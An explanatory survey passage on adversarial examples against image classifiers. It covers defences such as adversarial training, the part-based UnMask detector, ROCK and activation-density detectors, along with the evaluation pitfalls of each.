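# Extracting knowledge from deep networks to detect and correct adversarial examples

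## Adversarial examples and the two ways to defend a classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "bicycle" or "bird". An adversarial example is a picture to which an attacker has added a small change, often too small for a person to see, computed to make the classifier return the wrong label. Classifiers that do very well on ordinary pictures can fail almost completely on altered ones. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It labelled 94.1% of clean test images correctly and 0.7% of attacked ones.

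Builders can defend such a classifier in two broad ways. They can retrain it until small alterations to the input stop changing its answers, or they can leave it unchanged and add a detector, a component that scores each input as clean or adversarial. Many detectors extract information about the picture, such as the parts of the object in it or the network's activations (the numbers its layers produce while processing the picture), and check whether that information fits the predicted label.

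### The definition and the budget

Write x for a clean image, y for its true label and C for the classifier. An adversarial example is an input x + δ for which

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and C(x + δ) ≠ y.

Here δ is the perturbation the attacker adds, and the perturbation budget ε limits its size. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) instead requires the new label to differ from C(x), the classifier's label for the clean image. The two conditions are equivalent when the classifier labels the clean image correctly, and tests often start from such images.

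The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the overall size of a change to thousands of numbers. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget doesn't limit how many values the attacker can change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values by the full 8.

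The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget limits the total change across the image. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74. With a budget of 0.6, an attacker could change every value by a little under 3/255, or change one value by 153/255 and leave the rest alone. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, found that a budget of 0.1 cut a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 39.97% and that 0.6 cut it to zero. Some papers count in steps of 1/255 instead. Freitas, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *UNMASK*, which describes a defence that looks for object parts, write 8 for 8/255 and use the same scale for their L2 budgets of 300 and 600.

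Changes this small matter because their effects add up. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started from the fact that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes. But such changes can accumulate in a single unit that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The L∞ size of the change is ε for any image size, while the effect grows with n. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the sum grows by about 96m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for small changes to accumulate in them the same way, and they used that idea to build the first fast attack.

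Researchers now test defences against a fairly standard set of attacks:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step, moving every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's error.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps from a random starting point and pulls the result back inside the budget after each one.
- MI-FGSM accumulates the gradients of earlier steps as momentum, which helps its examples fool networks other than the one the attacker computed them on.
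- Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the wrong label, instead of spending a fixed budget.
- AutoAttack runs an ensemble of different attacks that leave the tester no parameters to tune.
- Square needs no gradients; it searches at random, guided only by the classifier's outputs.

### Robust and non-robust features

Goodfellow and colleagues put the weakness down to the network's linearity. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put it down to the data, and UnMask takes its two central formulas from them. A feature, in their framework, is any function f that turns an image into a number, for instance a measure of how furry the picture is. They take two classes for simplicity, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature to mean zero and variance one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0,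 if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E averages over labelled images. Such a feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other, so it helps to predict the label. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[ inf over δ ∈ Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where Δ is the set of allowed perturbations and inf picks the lowest value that the attacker can force. A robust feature still points to the right class, on average, after the attacker has done their worst to every image. A useful feature that fails this test for every γ ≥ 0 is non-robust.

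Suppose a wheel feature scores 0.8 on the first formula and an attacker can lower that score by at most 0.1. Its score stays at or above 0.7, so it is robust. Suppose a faint texture scores 0.3 and the same budget lets the attacker lower its score by 0.5. Its score can fall to −0.2, so it can point towards the wrong class.

Training for accuracy alone gives a network both kinds of feature, because it uses only the first formula. In the simplest version of the framework, the classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and returns the sign of the total. Training raises the correlation between that total and the label. The faint texture helps on clean images, so it gets a nonzero weight, and an attacker can then change the total by altering the texture.

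The best evidence for this comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a class at random, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, most of the resulting labels look wrong. Yet a new network trained on this set correctly labelled 63.3% of the unaltered test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. When they instead chose the new class by a fixed rule, so that the visible content consistently indicated the wrong class, accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. These results are hard to explain unless the perturbations carry patterns that predict the labels of ordinary images.

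How many adversarial examples the feature account explains is less settled. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an attack on the original also moved the copies' outputs. They reasoned that an attack that did so had altered features of the data that every copy learns, while one that barely moved them had exploited a flaw specific to one set of weights, which they call an adversarial bug. At a budget of 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks on the standard network counted as bugs by the loosest of their three cut-offs. At 8/255 the figure was 0.2%, so the feature account seems to explain nearly all successful attacks at that budget, at least for a network with standard training.

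Bugs were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues built attacked images that would not transfer to the copies, random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts returned 85.7% of them to their original label. Ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time under the same changes. This suggests that a detector that checks whether small changes to an image change its label will catch bugs more easily than the attacks that dominate at larger budgets.

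Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should be called features, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small pieces of robust features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless artefacts in the data. If that is right, there is no sharp distinction between the parts a person would name and the patterns an attacker can exploit, so a defence built on object parts cannot assume that its network detects those parts robustly.

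### Retraining, rejecting and correcting

Adversarial training changes the protected model, the classifier under defence, itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and L for its error on one image. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice the trainer uses PGD to find a damaging perturbation of each training image, adjusts the weights so that the network labels the perturbed images correctly, and repeats. Non-robust features no longer lower the error, because the attack flips them first.

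In 2017, adversarial training gave 46% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The adversarially trained network in Crawford and colleagues' 2026 experiments reached 61.6% with perturbations of up to 8/255, but the tests differ, so the gap is only a rough measure of progress. Training this way lowered accuracy on clean images to 87.8%, compared with 94.1% for the standard network. Protection also depends heavily on the size of the perturbation allowed, and at 16/255 the same network's accuracy fell to 14.2%.

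A detector does not change the protected model's weights. *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (2021) recommends detection for systems already in use because they do not need retraining, and adds that flagged inputs can help identify a compromised source. After flagging an input, the system can reject the prediction or correct it. A system that rejects the prediction does not act on it, and might take another picture or pass the original to a person. Correction replaces the prediction with a label meant to be the true one.

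Correction asks for more. To reject a picture labelled "bird", the system needs only enough evidence that the label does not fit. To correct it, the evidence has to single out "bicycle" among all the other classes. Mistakes cost more too, since a false alarm under correction can turn a right answer into a wrong one, where rejection would only have withheld it. (In theory, detecting and classifying are more closely linked than this contrast implies.)

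Retraining and detection are not the only defenses. Yun and colleagues list input purification as a separate family. It tries to filter out the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier, but they note that it often fails against attackers who anticipate it. Retraining and detection can also be combined by adding a detector to an adversarially trained classifier.

### What "extracted knowledge" means

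*Extracting Knowledge For Adversarial Detection and Defense in Deep Learning* (Freitas, Chen and Chau, 2019) uses the phrase for the visible building blocks of an object. The phrase can also refer more broadly to any information about an input, other than its predicted label, that a defence can compare with that label.

Some of this information is already inside the protected model. Every layer produces activations for an image, but the final label omits most of their detail. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) describes a method that traces the critical flow of data through the network for each image. Adversarial images activated different functional blocks from normal ones. The method leaves the network's structure unchanged and requires no knowledge of a specific attack.

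Other defences add a second network. A classifier trained on whole-image labels outputs only a label such as "bicycle", because its training labels don't cover parts such as wheels. A part extractor, a network trained to find object parts, supplies that information. If the classifier labels an image "bird" but the extractor finds wheels, a frame and a saddle, the label is suspect.

Each source has drawbacks. Activations take almost no extra computation to obtain, but they come from the same weights that the attacker has just fooled, and they may not mean anything to a person. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a model can be both faithful and meaningful to humans as long as the model relies on non-robust features. A second network can work with parts that people recognise, but someone has to train and run it, and it makes errors of its own. Detectors also vary a lot in how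 many parameters they add. For one ResNet-110 classifier, Yun and colleagues calculated that a detector using an external pretrained network added 11.91 times the classifier's own parameter count, while their detector, which reads the classifier's layers, added 1.49 times.

### What the attacker knows, and how to score a defence

Freitas and colleagues define a grey-box attack as one in which the attacker has full access to the protected classifier but no information about the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows both and designs a perturbation that changes the label while keeping the detector's score low. A black-box attacker has no access to either and works from the classifier's outputs or a substitute network.

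Papers use inconsistent terms for what an attacker knows. Aldahdooh and colleagues use "gray box" for an attacker who has the training data but not the architecture, and "limited knowledge" for one who knows what type of detector is in place. Yun and colleagues use "limited knowledge" for an attacker who is unaware of the detector, which is the grey-box case described earlier in this section. Results against an unaware attacker show how a defence performs while it stays secret, but they are weak evidence of its strength once somebody has read the paper describing it.

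A detector gives each input a score and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags. A more sensitive threshold raises both. ROC-AUC summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. ROC-AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but a working system runs at one threshold, and a detector with a high ROC-AUC can still detect poorly at the low false-positive rates that most users would insist on.

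A detector's false-positive rate needs to be low because attacks are usually rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are adversarial, and that a detector catches 80% of them with a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 80 adversarial images and 495 clean ones.

The detection rate also does not reflect the classifier's own robustness, which may be enough to stop some attacks. Yun and colleagues therefore report system robust accuracy, the share of correctly classified inputs for which an attack either fails to change the label or is detected. Suppose an attacker starts with 1,000 correctly classified images and changes the label of 900, and the detector flags 720 of those. The attack succeeds on the remaining 180, so system robust accuracy is 82%. This figure must be read alongside the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags every input scores 100%. Yun and colleagues report results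 at false-positive rates from 5% to 50%, and at 50% the system rejects half of its legitimate inputs. System robust accuracy also counts a flagged image as a success even if its true label is never recovered, so a defence that corrects labels also needs to report the share of attacked images that end up with their true label.

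## Checking a prediction against the object's visible parts

UnMask, which Freitas and colleagues introduced in 2019 and extended in 2020, checks a predicted label against the parts of the object in the picture. If the parts fit the label poorly, UnMask treats the mismatch as evidence of an attack and uses the parts to choose a replacement label.

### How UnMask works

Besides the protected model, UnMask needs a part extractor and a class-part matrix, a table that marks which parts each class has. Freitas and colleagues built the matrix from PASCAL-Part, a dataset in which Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014, *pascal parts*) outlined the parts of objects in 20 everyday classes. The original labels are finer than the check needs, with 18 kinds of leg, such as "right front lower leg". Freitas and colleagues merged these into one, and had 44 parts after all the merging.

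The extractor is a Mask R-CNN, a network that finds regions in an image, labels each one and outlines it pixel by pixel. People normally train it on outlines of whole objects, but Freitas and colleagues used outlines of parts. PASCAL-Part provided 180,423 of these in 9,323 images, and they kept a fifth of the images for validation and testing. Their extractor reached a mean average precision of 0.56. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the parts and reports fewer that aren't there. A score of 0.56 is normal for Mask R-CNN, but it means the extractor makes many mistakes.

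Write V[c] for the set of parts that the matrix lists for class c. For each image, UnMask does the following:

1. The protected model predicts a class ŷ.
2. The extractor returns P, the set of parts it found.
3. The system computes the Jaccard similarity of P and V[ŷ], which is the number of parts in both sets divided by the number in either: J(P, V[ŷ]) = |P ∩ V[ŷ]| / |P ∪ V[ŷ]|.
4. If 1 − J(P, V[ŷ]) is at least a threshold t, the system flags the image. Otherwise it keeps ŷ.
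5. For a flagged image, it returns the class c with the highest J(P, V[c]).

The last step of the printed algorithm mistakenly picks the class with the lowest similarity, and one sentence of the 2020 text reverses the threshold test by mistake.

### A bicycle called a bird, and a cat called a dog

After merging, PASCAL-Part's list for a bicycle is wheel, handlebar, headlight and saddle. Its list for a bird is beak, eye, foot, head, leg, neck, tail, torso and wing. Suppose an attack makes the protected model label a bicycle as a bird, and the extractor finds a wheel, a handlebar and a saddle. None of these is a bird part, so the similarity is 0/12 = 0 and the system flags the image at any threshold.

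Correction is harder even here. The three parts match the bicycle list with a similarity of 3/4, but a motorbike has the same four merged parts, so it scores 3/4 as well. In the original PASCAL-Part labels a chain wheel sets the bicycle apart, and the merged matrix counts that as just another wheel. The system can tell that the picture doesn't show a bird, but it has no basis for choosing between the other two. (Freitas and colleagues use the bicycle as their illustration, but none of their experiments included the class.)

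Suppose an attack makes the model label a cat "dog". PASCAL-Part lists nine merged parts for a cat: ear, eye, head, leg, neck, nose, paw, tail and torso. A dog has the same nine plus a muzzle. If the extractor finds all nine cat parts and nothing else, the similarity to "dog" is 9/10. A clean photograph of a dog whose tail is out of view also scores 9/10, so any threshold that flags the attacked cat also flags that dog. If the system flagged the cat, it could correct the label, because the parts match "cat" perfectly. But a single falsely detected muzzle would make them match "dog" perfectly instead.

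The check cannot distinguish some pairs of classes. Chen and colleagues give buses and cars identical part lists, so an attack that changes the prediction from one to the other leaves the similarity unchanged. Boats, chairs, dining tables and sofas have no part lists.

### Why shared parts matter more than the number of classes

Freitas and colleagues tested UnMask on four small sets of classes. For each set, the table gives the share of distinct parts that belong to more than one class, and UnMask's accuracy when the protected model was a ResNet-50. The budgets are in steps of 1/255.

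| Classes | Distinct parts | Overlap | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, UnMask | Accuracy under PGD, L2 budget 300 | Accuracy under MI-FGSM, L∞ budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car, person, train | 29 | 6.89% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| bird, dog, person | 18 | 50.00% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| bottle, car, dog, person, train | 34 | 23.53% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
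| bird, car, dog, person, train | 34 | 29.41% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Detection was better on the five-class set with 23.53% overlap than on the three-class set with 50%. This makes sense because the detector compares only the parts it found with the parts expected of the predicted class, and adding more classes changes neither list. The score depends on how many parts the true class shares with the predicted one. If the extractor works perfectly, a car labelled "person" scores 0 because the two classes share no parts, while a dog labelled "bird" scores 0.46 because they share six of 13.

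Clean images also score well below 1, because parts are often hidden. A car seen from the front might show six of its eleven listed parts and score 0.55. A threshold between that score and those of the wrong labels has plenty of room if the wrong labels score close to 0, even with a mediocre extractor, but hardly any if they score 0.46.

Correction is different because it searches the lists of all the classes, so more classes give the system more ways to choose the wrong one. Freitas and colleagues call overlap the dominant factor here too, but their results support this less clearly. With ResNet-50, the five-class set with 29.41% overlap did worse than the three-class set with 50% in all eight attack settings.

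Freitas and colleagues think good results on classes that share few parts are enough. They argue that mistaking a car for a person usually matters more than mistaking a dog for a cat, and that builders can choose such classes. Some builders can, but the job often determines the classes. A traffic-sign reader, for example, has to tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign, and both are painted plates on poles. Freitas and colleagues also tested only untargeted attacks, which succeed if they produce any wrong label. An attacker who can steer the classifier towards a particular label could pick one with a similar part list.

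### How well it detected and corrected attacks

The 2020 tests used two grey-box attacks, PGD and MI-FGSM, each with two L∞ and two L2 budgets, for eight settings in total. On the car, person and train set, with a DenseNet-121 as the protected model, the detector's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.95 to 0.969. The best-known figure, 96.75% of attacks detected at a false-positive rate of 9.66%, is for MI-FGSM with the smaller L2 budget on this lowest-overlap set.

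Corrected accuracy depended heavily on the attack. The highest was 0.93, for DenseNet-121 on the easiest set under PGD with the smaller L2 budget, and the figure fell to 0.55 for ResNet-50 on the hardest combination in the table. On clean images from the easiest set, UnMask lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.98 to 0.94. If the threshold was close to the one used for the 9.66% figure, more than half of the false alarms must not have reduced accuracy, presumably because the parts matched the original label better than any other.

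The L∞ PGD results may overstate how well the defence works. At a budget of 16/255, the undefended ResNet-50 still classified 15% to 22% of images correctly under PGD, depending on the class set, but none under MI-FGSM. A well-tuned PGD attack should also have reduced an undefended network's accuracy to nearly zero at that budget.

MI-FGSM also hurt UnMask more, although it did not target the part extractor. The 2019 experiments by Freitas and colleagues showed a similar pattern with one-step attacks. On the easiest set, with a VGG-16 as the protected model and a perturbation budget of 16/255, UnMask classified 89.89% of PGD images correctly but only 73.44% of FGSM images. They attribute this to one-step attacks transferring better between networks. UnMask's accuracy therefore depends partly on how much a perturbation built for one network disturbs another, and an attacker who knew about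 the extractor could target it directly.

### The comparison with adversarial training

Freitas and colleagues found UnMask 31.18 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training, averaged over all eight attack settings, both classifiers and all four class sets. But the two defences almost certainly did not face equally informed attackers.

An attack on only the protected model misses the part of UnMask that corrects predictions. Adversarial training puts its protection in the classifier's own weights, so an attacker with full access to the classifier also has full access to the defence. The results are consistent with the attack having had this access. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.00 under MI-FGSM at 16/255 on both three-class sets, which would be surprising if the perturbations had come from another network.

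The perturbation budgets also favoured UnMask. Freitas and colleagues trained the competing networks against perturbations of up to 4/255, because this gave the best average accuracy on their validation images, and then tested them at 8/255 and 16/255 in the L∞ settings. On clean images the two defences were close, at 0.94 for UnMask and 0.96 for adversarial training on the easiest set with ResNet-50. The comparison therefore supports UnMask against attackers who don't know about it, but provides little evidence about which defence would do better if both were public.

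A builder can also pair UnMask with a more robust protected model. In *Adversarial Detection and Defense in Deep learning*, a master's thesis from Leiden University, Xiong (2021) added four feature-denoising blocks to the protected model. Each block smooths a layer's output by taking weighted averages of similar values elsewhere in the image, which reduces some of the noise that a perturbation causes, and then adds the result back to the original output. Under MI-FGSM with an L∞ budget of 16/255, UnMask's average accuracy over the four class sets rose from 61.88% to 77.42%. Over all eight settings, the average rose from 80.48% to 87.01%.

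It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the blocks, because Xiong also changed the backbone from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-101. In a small preliminary test on dogs and birds, that change alone raised average accuracy from 77.6% to 80.8%. Without UnMask, the new model also classified 18.33% of attacked images correctly, compared with about 6% for the old one, so UnMask had fewer errors to fix.

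### Classifiers that work from parts

A model can also recognise objects from their parts alone, without a whole-image classifier. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents one such model, ROCK. ROCK has no separate prediction to check, so it doesn't flag adversarial examples and only tries to label them correctly.

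ROCK starts with a segmentation network, which assigns each cell of a 28 × 28 grid to a part or to the background. The parts are specific to a class, so a bird's head and a cat's head have different labels, whereas UnMask has a single "head" that even covers the front of a train. For each part, ROCK keeps the largest connected patch and ignores stray fragments. It then checks which patches touch each other. Li and colleagues wrote rules for which parts should be joined in each class; a bird's torso, for example, should be joined to its head and its legs. The score of class c is

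S_c = Σ N_r · m_r · P_r / Σ N_r,

where both sums run over the rules r for that class. The value m_r is 1 if the two parts in the rule touch and 0 if they don't, P_r is the network's total confidence over the area of those two parts, and N_r is the number of times the link occurs in the training set. ROCK returns the class with the highest score. Suppose a class has two rules, and the head touches the torso 800 times in training while a wing touches it 200 times. The first rule then gets 80% of the weight, and an attack that hides the wing leaves most of the score intact.

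Li and colleagues designed five attacks with knowledge of how ROCK works and reported the lowest accuracy any of them produced. On ten classes from PASCAL-Part, ROCK labelled 80.7% of clean images correctly, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50. At an L∞ budget of 1/255, its accuracy was 28.2%, compared with 3.5% for the ResNet-50. At 2/255, the figures were 8.6% and 0%. Both budgets are tiny, so using parts doesn't by itself make a classifier secure.

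They helped more in combination with adversarial training. With the strongest training recipe that Li and colleagues used on both models, ROCK reached 31.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 26.3% for the ResNet-50. ROCK was also slightly more accurate on clean images, at 73.4% compared with 70.9%.

Some of ROCK's apparent robustness under standard training may only reflect the difficulty of running the attack. Li and colleagues tested ROCK with pieces removed. At 1/255, a version that segmented whole objects scored 14.4%, a version with parts but no rules scored 19.4%, and adding the rules raised this to 27.5%. Weighting the rules by how often they occur added less than a point. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rules, which gradient-based attacks can't handle directly because a link between two parts is either present or absent and so has no gradient.

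Li and colleagues tried attacks that need no gradients from the model. ROCK kept 52.3% accuracy at 8/255 against one of them, SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs. That doesn't settle the question, because their gradient-based attacks had already reduced ROCK's accuracy to 8.6% at 2/255. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, acknowledges that ROCK's robustness could be overestimated for this reason.

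In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues developed a similar method that replaces the written rules with a small classifier, which learns how the segmented parts indicate a class. According to the PartImageNet++ paper, the method was tested on only 11 broad categories because few datasets had part labels. The paper also criticises both approaches for adding many parameters at test time.

Its alternative, called MPM, uses parts only to train the classifier. Li and colleagues labelled parts by hand in 100 images for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, a standard benchmark of about 1.3 million training images. They trained a segmentation network on these and used it to label the parts in the remaining images. The classifier then learned to predict parts alongside its normal task, using side layers added to the network. The finished model takes no extra computation to run. When MPM was combined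 with adversarial training, the classifier was more robust on ImageNet-1K than strong adversarially trained baselines, both to the type of attack used in training and to others.

MPM shows that part labels can be useful at a much larger scale than in UnMask or ROCK. But unlike UnMask, it requires the builder to retrain the classifier, and it has no list of parts to compare with the prediction, so it can't flag a suspicious image or show a person why the image is suspicious.

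### Logical rules between classes

Logical rules are a more general way than part lists to write down what a class implies. Melacci and colleagues proposed using such rules to train classifiers and to reject adversarial examples, and Sotgiu's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2023), develops the approach. In one example, the classes are cat, animal, motorbike and vehicle. The rules are that every cat is an animal and every motorbike is a vehicle, so a classifier that gives a high score to "cat" and a low score to "animal" violates the first rule.

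To use a rule in training, the system has to turn it into a numerical penalty. A common penalty for "every cat is an animal" is the score for "cat" multiplied by one minus the score for "animal". If the scores are 0.9 and 0.95, the penalty is 0.045. If an attack raises "cat" to 0.9 while "animal" stays at 0.2, the penalty is 0.72. Training keeps these penalties low. It can also use unlabelled images, because checking a rule doesn't require the true label. At test time, the system rejects an input whose total penalty exceeds a threshold.

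This also works for classifiers that return only one label. The network predicts additional classes, such as "animal", without showing them to the user, and checks them against its main answer. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) notes that the approach requires a super-class to create its rejection rules. A list of unrelated classes would provide little basis for such rules.

Sotgiu describes attacks on a picture of an albatross from a dataset of animals. An attacker who didn't know about the rules changed the predicted label to "ostrich", but the penalty stayed above the threshold and the system rejected the image. An attacker who knew about the rules changed the label in the same way, then kept adjusting the picture until the penalty fell below the threshold and the system accepted it. In general, Sotgiu found the thesis's defences most effective against attackers who were unaware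 of them.

All the scores in this check come from one network, so an attacker can adjust them together. The Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline (KEMLP) instead spreads the knowledge over several independent models, which Li and colleagues describe as running in parallel with the main network and helping to classify a traffic sign. One model might look for an eight-sided outline, which a stop sign should have and a speed limit sign should not. This approach is closer to UnMask and has the same practical drawback, which is that it needs a reliable detector for each piece of knowledge.

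### What it costs to use parts

The main expense is labelling. In 2019 Freitas and colleagues already listed reducing UnMask's dependence on expensive annotation as work in progress. They have released their code and a trained extractor, but these help only if the classes to protect are among the PASCAL classes. For other classes, PartImageNet++ gives an idea of the work involved. Its 50 annotators spent about 8,000 hours labelling 91,000 images, or a little over five minutes per image. The other 9,000 images came from an older dataset.

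General-purpose segmentation models don't yet remove the need for this labeling. Li and colleagues tried two, SAM and VLPart, and found that neither could divide objects into correctly named parts without training on the new labels.

The larger dataset also shows that UnMask's check would be hard to scale up. For most four-legged animals, the volunteers who helped choose the parts considered head, body, foot and tail sufficient. Many of ImageNet's animals would therefore have identical part lists, and UnMask couldn't distinguish them. In addition, 46% of the labelled images have only one or two part outlines. Finding two of four expected parts gives a similarity of only 0.5 even on a clean picture, and with so few parts, missing or falsely detecting one would change the score a lot.

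Speed was another limitation in 2020. The extractor was the slowest step in the system, processing up to four images a second on one Nvidia Titan X graphics card. Freitas and colleagues note that more cards would raise the throughput, though each image would still need to pass through a second, slower network.

Finally, they tested only images that contained a single class of object. In a clean photograph of a person riding a bicycle, correctly labelled "bicycle", a perfect extractor would find the bicycle's four parts and the person's 13. The similarity would be 4/17, or about 0.24, for "bicycle" and 13/17, or about 0.76, for "person", so if the system flagged the image, it would replace the correct label with "person". To avoid this, it would have to work out which parts belong to which object before comparing them with a list.

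## Measuring how unusual a network's activations are

Listing the parts of every class takes a lot of work, and a parts check fails for classes that share most of their parts. A detector can avoid both problems by using the protected model's own activations, which the model already computes for every image. The detector learns what these activations normally look like and scores each new image by how far its activations differ from normal.

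### How a small change grows inside a network

An attacker can choose small pixel changes whose effects add up, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Suppose every weight in a sum over a CIFAR-10 image has size m. Moving each pixel value up or down by 8/255 at random typically changes the sum by about 1.7m, while an attacker who chooses each direction can change it by 96m.

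The next layer takes such sums as its inputs, so the change can grow again. If each of ten layers made it 1.5 times as large, it would end up about 58 times its original size. Real layers are less regular, and some shrink the change. Yun and colleagues describe this growth with Lipschitz constants. A layer's Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much it can magnify the difference between two inputs. If z_k(x) stands for the activations of layer k, then

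‖z_{k+1}(x′) − z_{k+1}(x)‖ ≤ L_{k+1} · ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖.

A layer that multiplies some difference by 20 has a constant of at least 20, and ordinary training puts no limit on these constants.

So an attack that changes the label has to cause a large change somewhere between the pixels and the output, even if the picture looks the same. The detector can't measure that change directly because it never receives the clean original, so it has to compare the attacked image's activations with those of other clean images.

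### Density and distance

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how many training images of the predicted class have similar activations. They used the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. Write φ(x) for its activations. Their kernel density score is

K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ² ),

where the sum runs over the training images x_i of the predicted class, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 adds 0.37 to the score and one at distance 3 adds about 0.0001. If an attacked bicycle gets the label "bird" but its activations are still some way from those of real birds, its score will be low.

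When Feinman and colleagues ran an iterative attack on handwritten digits, the density under the true class fell and the density under the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed around the step where the label changed. The density score works poorly if the attack moves the image very close to the wrong class, so they added a second measure based on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. They kept dropout on at test time, ran each image through the network 50 times, and measured how much the outputs varied.

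The two scores respond differently when an attack runs longer. On CIFAR-10, an attack that stopped as soon as the label changed raised the output variance for 83.4% of images and lowered the density for 76.4%. When the same attack ran well past that point, it raised the variance for only 4.0% of images but lowered the density for 98.8%. The longer attack made the network predict the wrong label consistently, but it pushed the activations into a region with few training images.

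A detector that combined both scores had an overall ROC-AUC of 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.926 on the digits. The density score needs only clean images, but the combined detector also needs attacked ones, because Feinman and colleagues used them to learn how to weight the two scores.

Ordinary distance has a weakness here, which is that some activations vary a lot among clean images and others hardly at all. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, corrected for this with the Mahalanobis distance. They modelled the activations f(x) of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all the classes share. The matrix records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. The score is

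M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, and a class has mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The squared distance of a point (a, b) from the mean, scaled by the variances, is a²/4 + b²/0.25. This is 1 + 4 = 5 for (2, 1) and 4 for (4, 0), so (2, 1) is more unusual, even though its ordinary distance from the mean is 2.24 and that of (4, 0) is 4. The point (2, 1) is one standard deviation from the mean in the first activation and two in the second, while (4, 0) is two standard deviations away in the first only.

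Lee and colleagues chose Gaussian clouds because they lead to the same formula for class probabilities that a standard output layer uses. They also found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was as accurate as the network's own output. This is decent evidence that the classes form separate clusters, but it doesn't show that the clusters are Gaussian.

The score uses the nearest class, which may not be the predicted class. An attack that moves a bicycle image's final-layer activations into the middle of those for birds therefore gets a normal score at that layer. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by adding up scores from several layers, using weights they learned from clean and attacked images. Scores from earlier layers often separated attacked images from clean ones better than the final layer's score did. Before scoring each image, Lee and colleagues also changed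 it slightly in the direction that raised its score, which helped separate normal images from unusual ones.

Their detector beat earlier detectors by a wide margin on harder attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.958 against Carlini-Wagner, compared with 0.559 for a detector based on kernel density. Each detector in this comparison was trained on the same attack it was tested on.

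### Counting neighbours

Two other methods from 2018 look at an image's nearest neighbours among clean images. Ma and colleagues used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle around a point gives four times as many neighbours. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a sphere gives eight times as many. Ma and colleagues estimated the dimension from the distances r_1 to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

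LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹.

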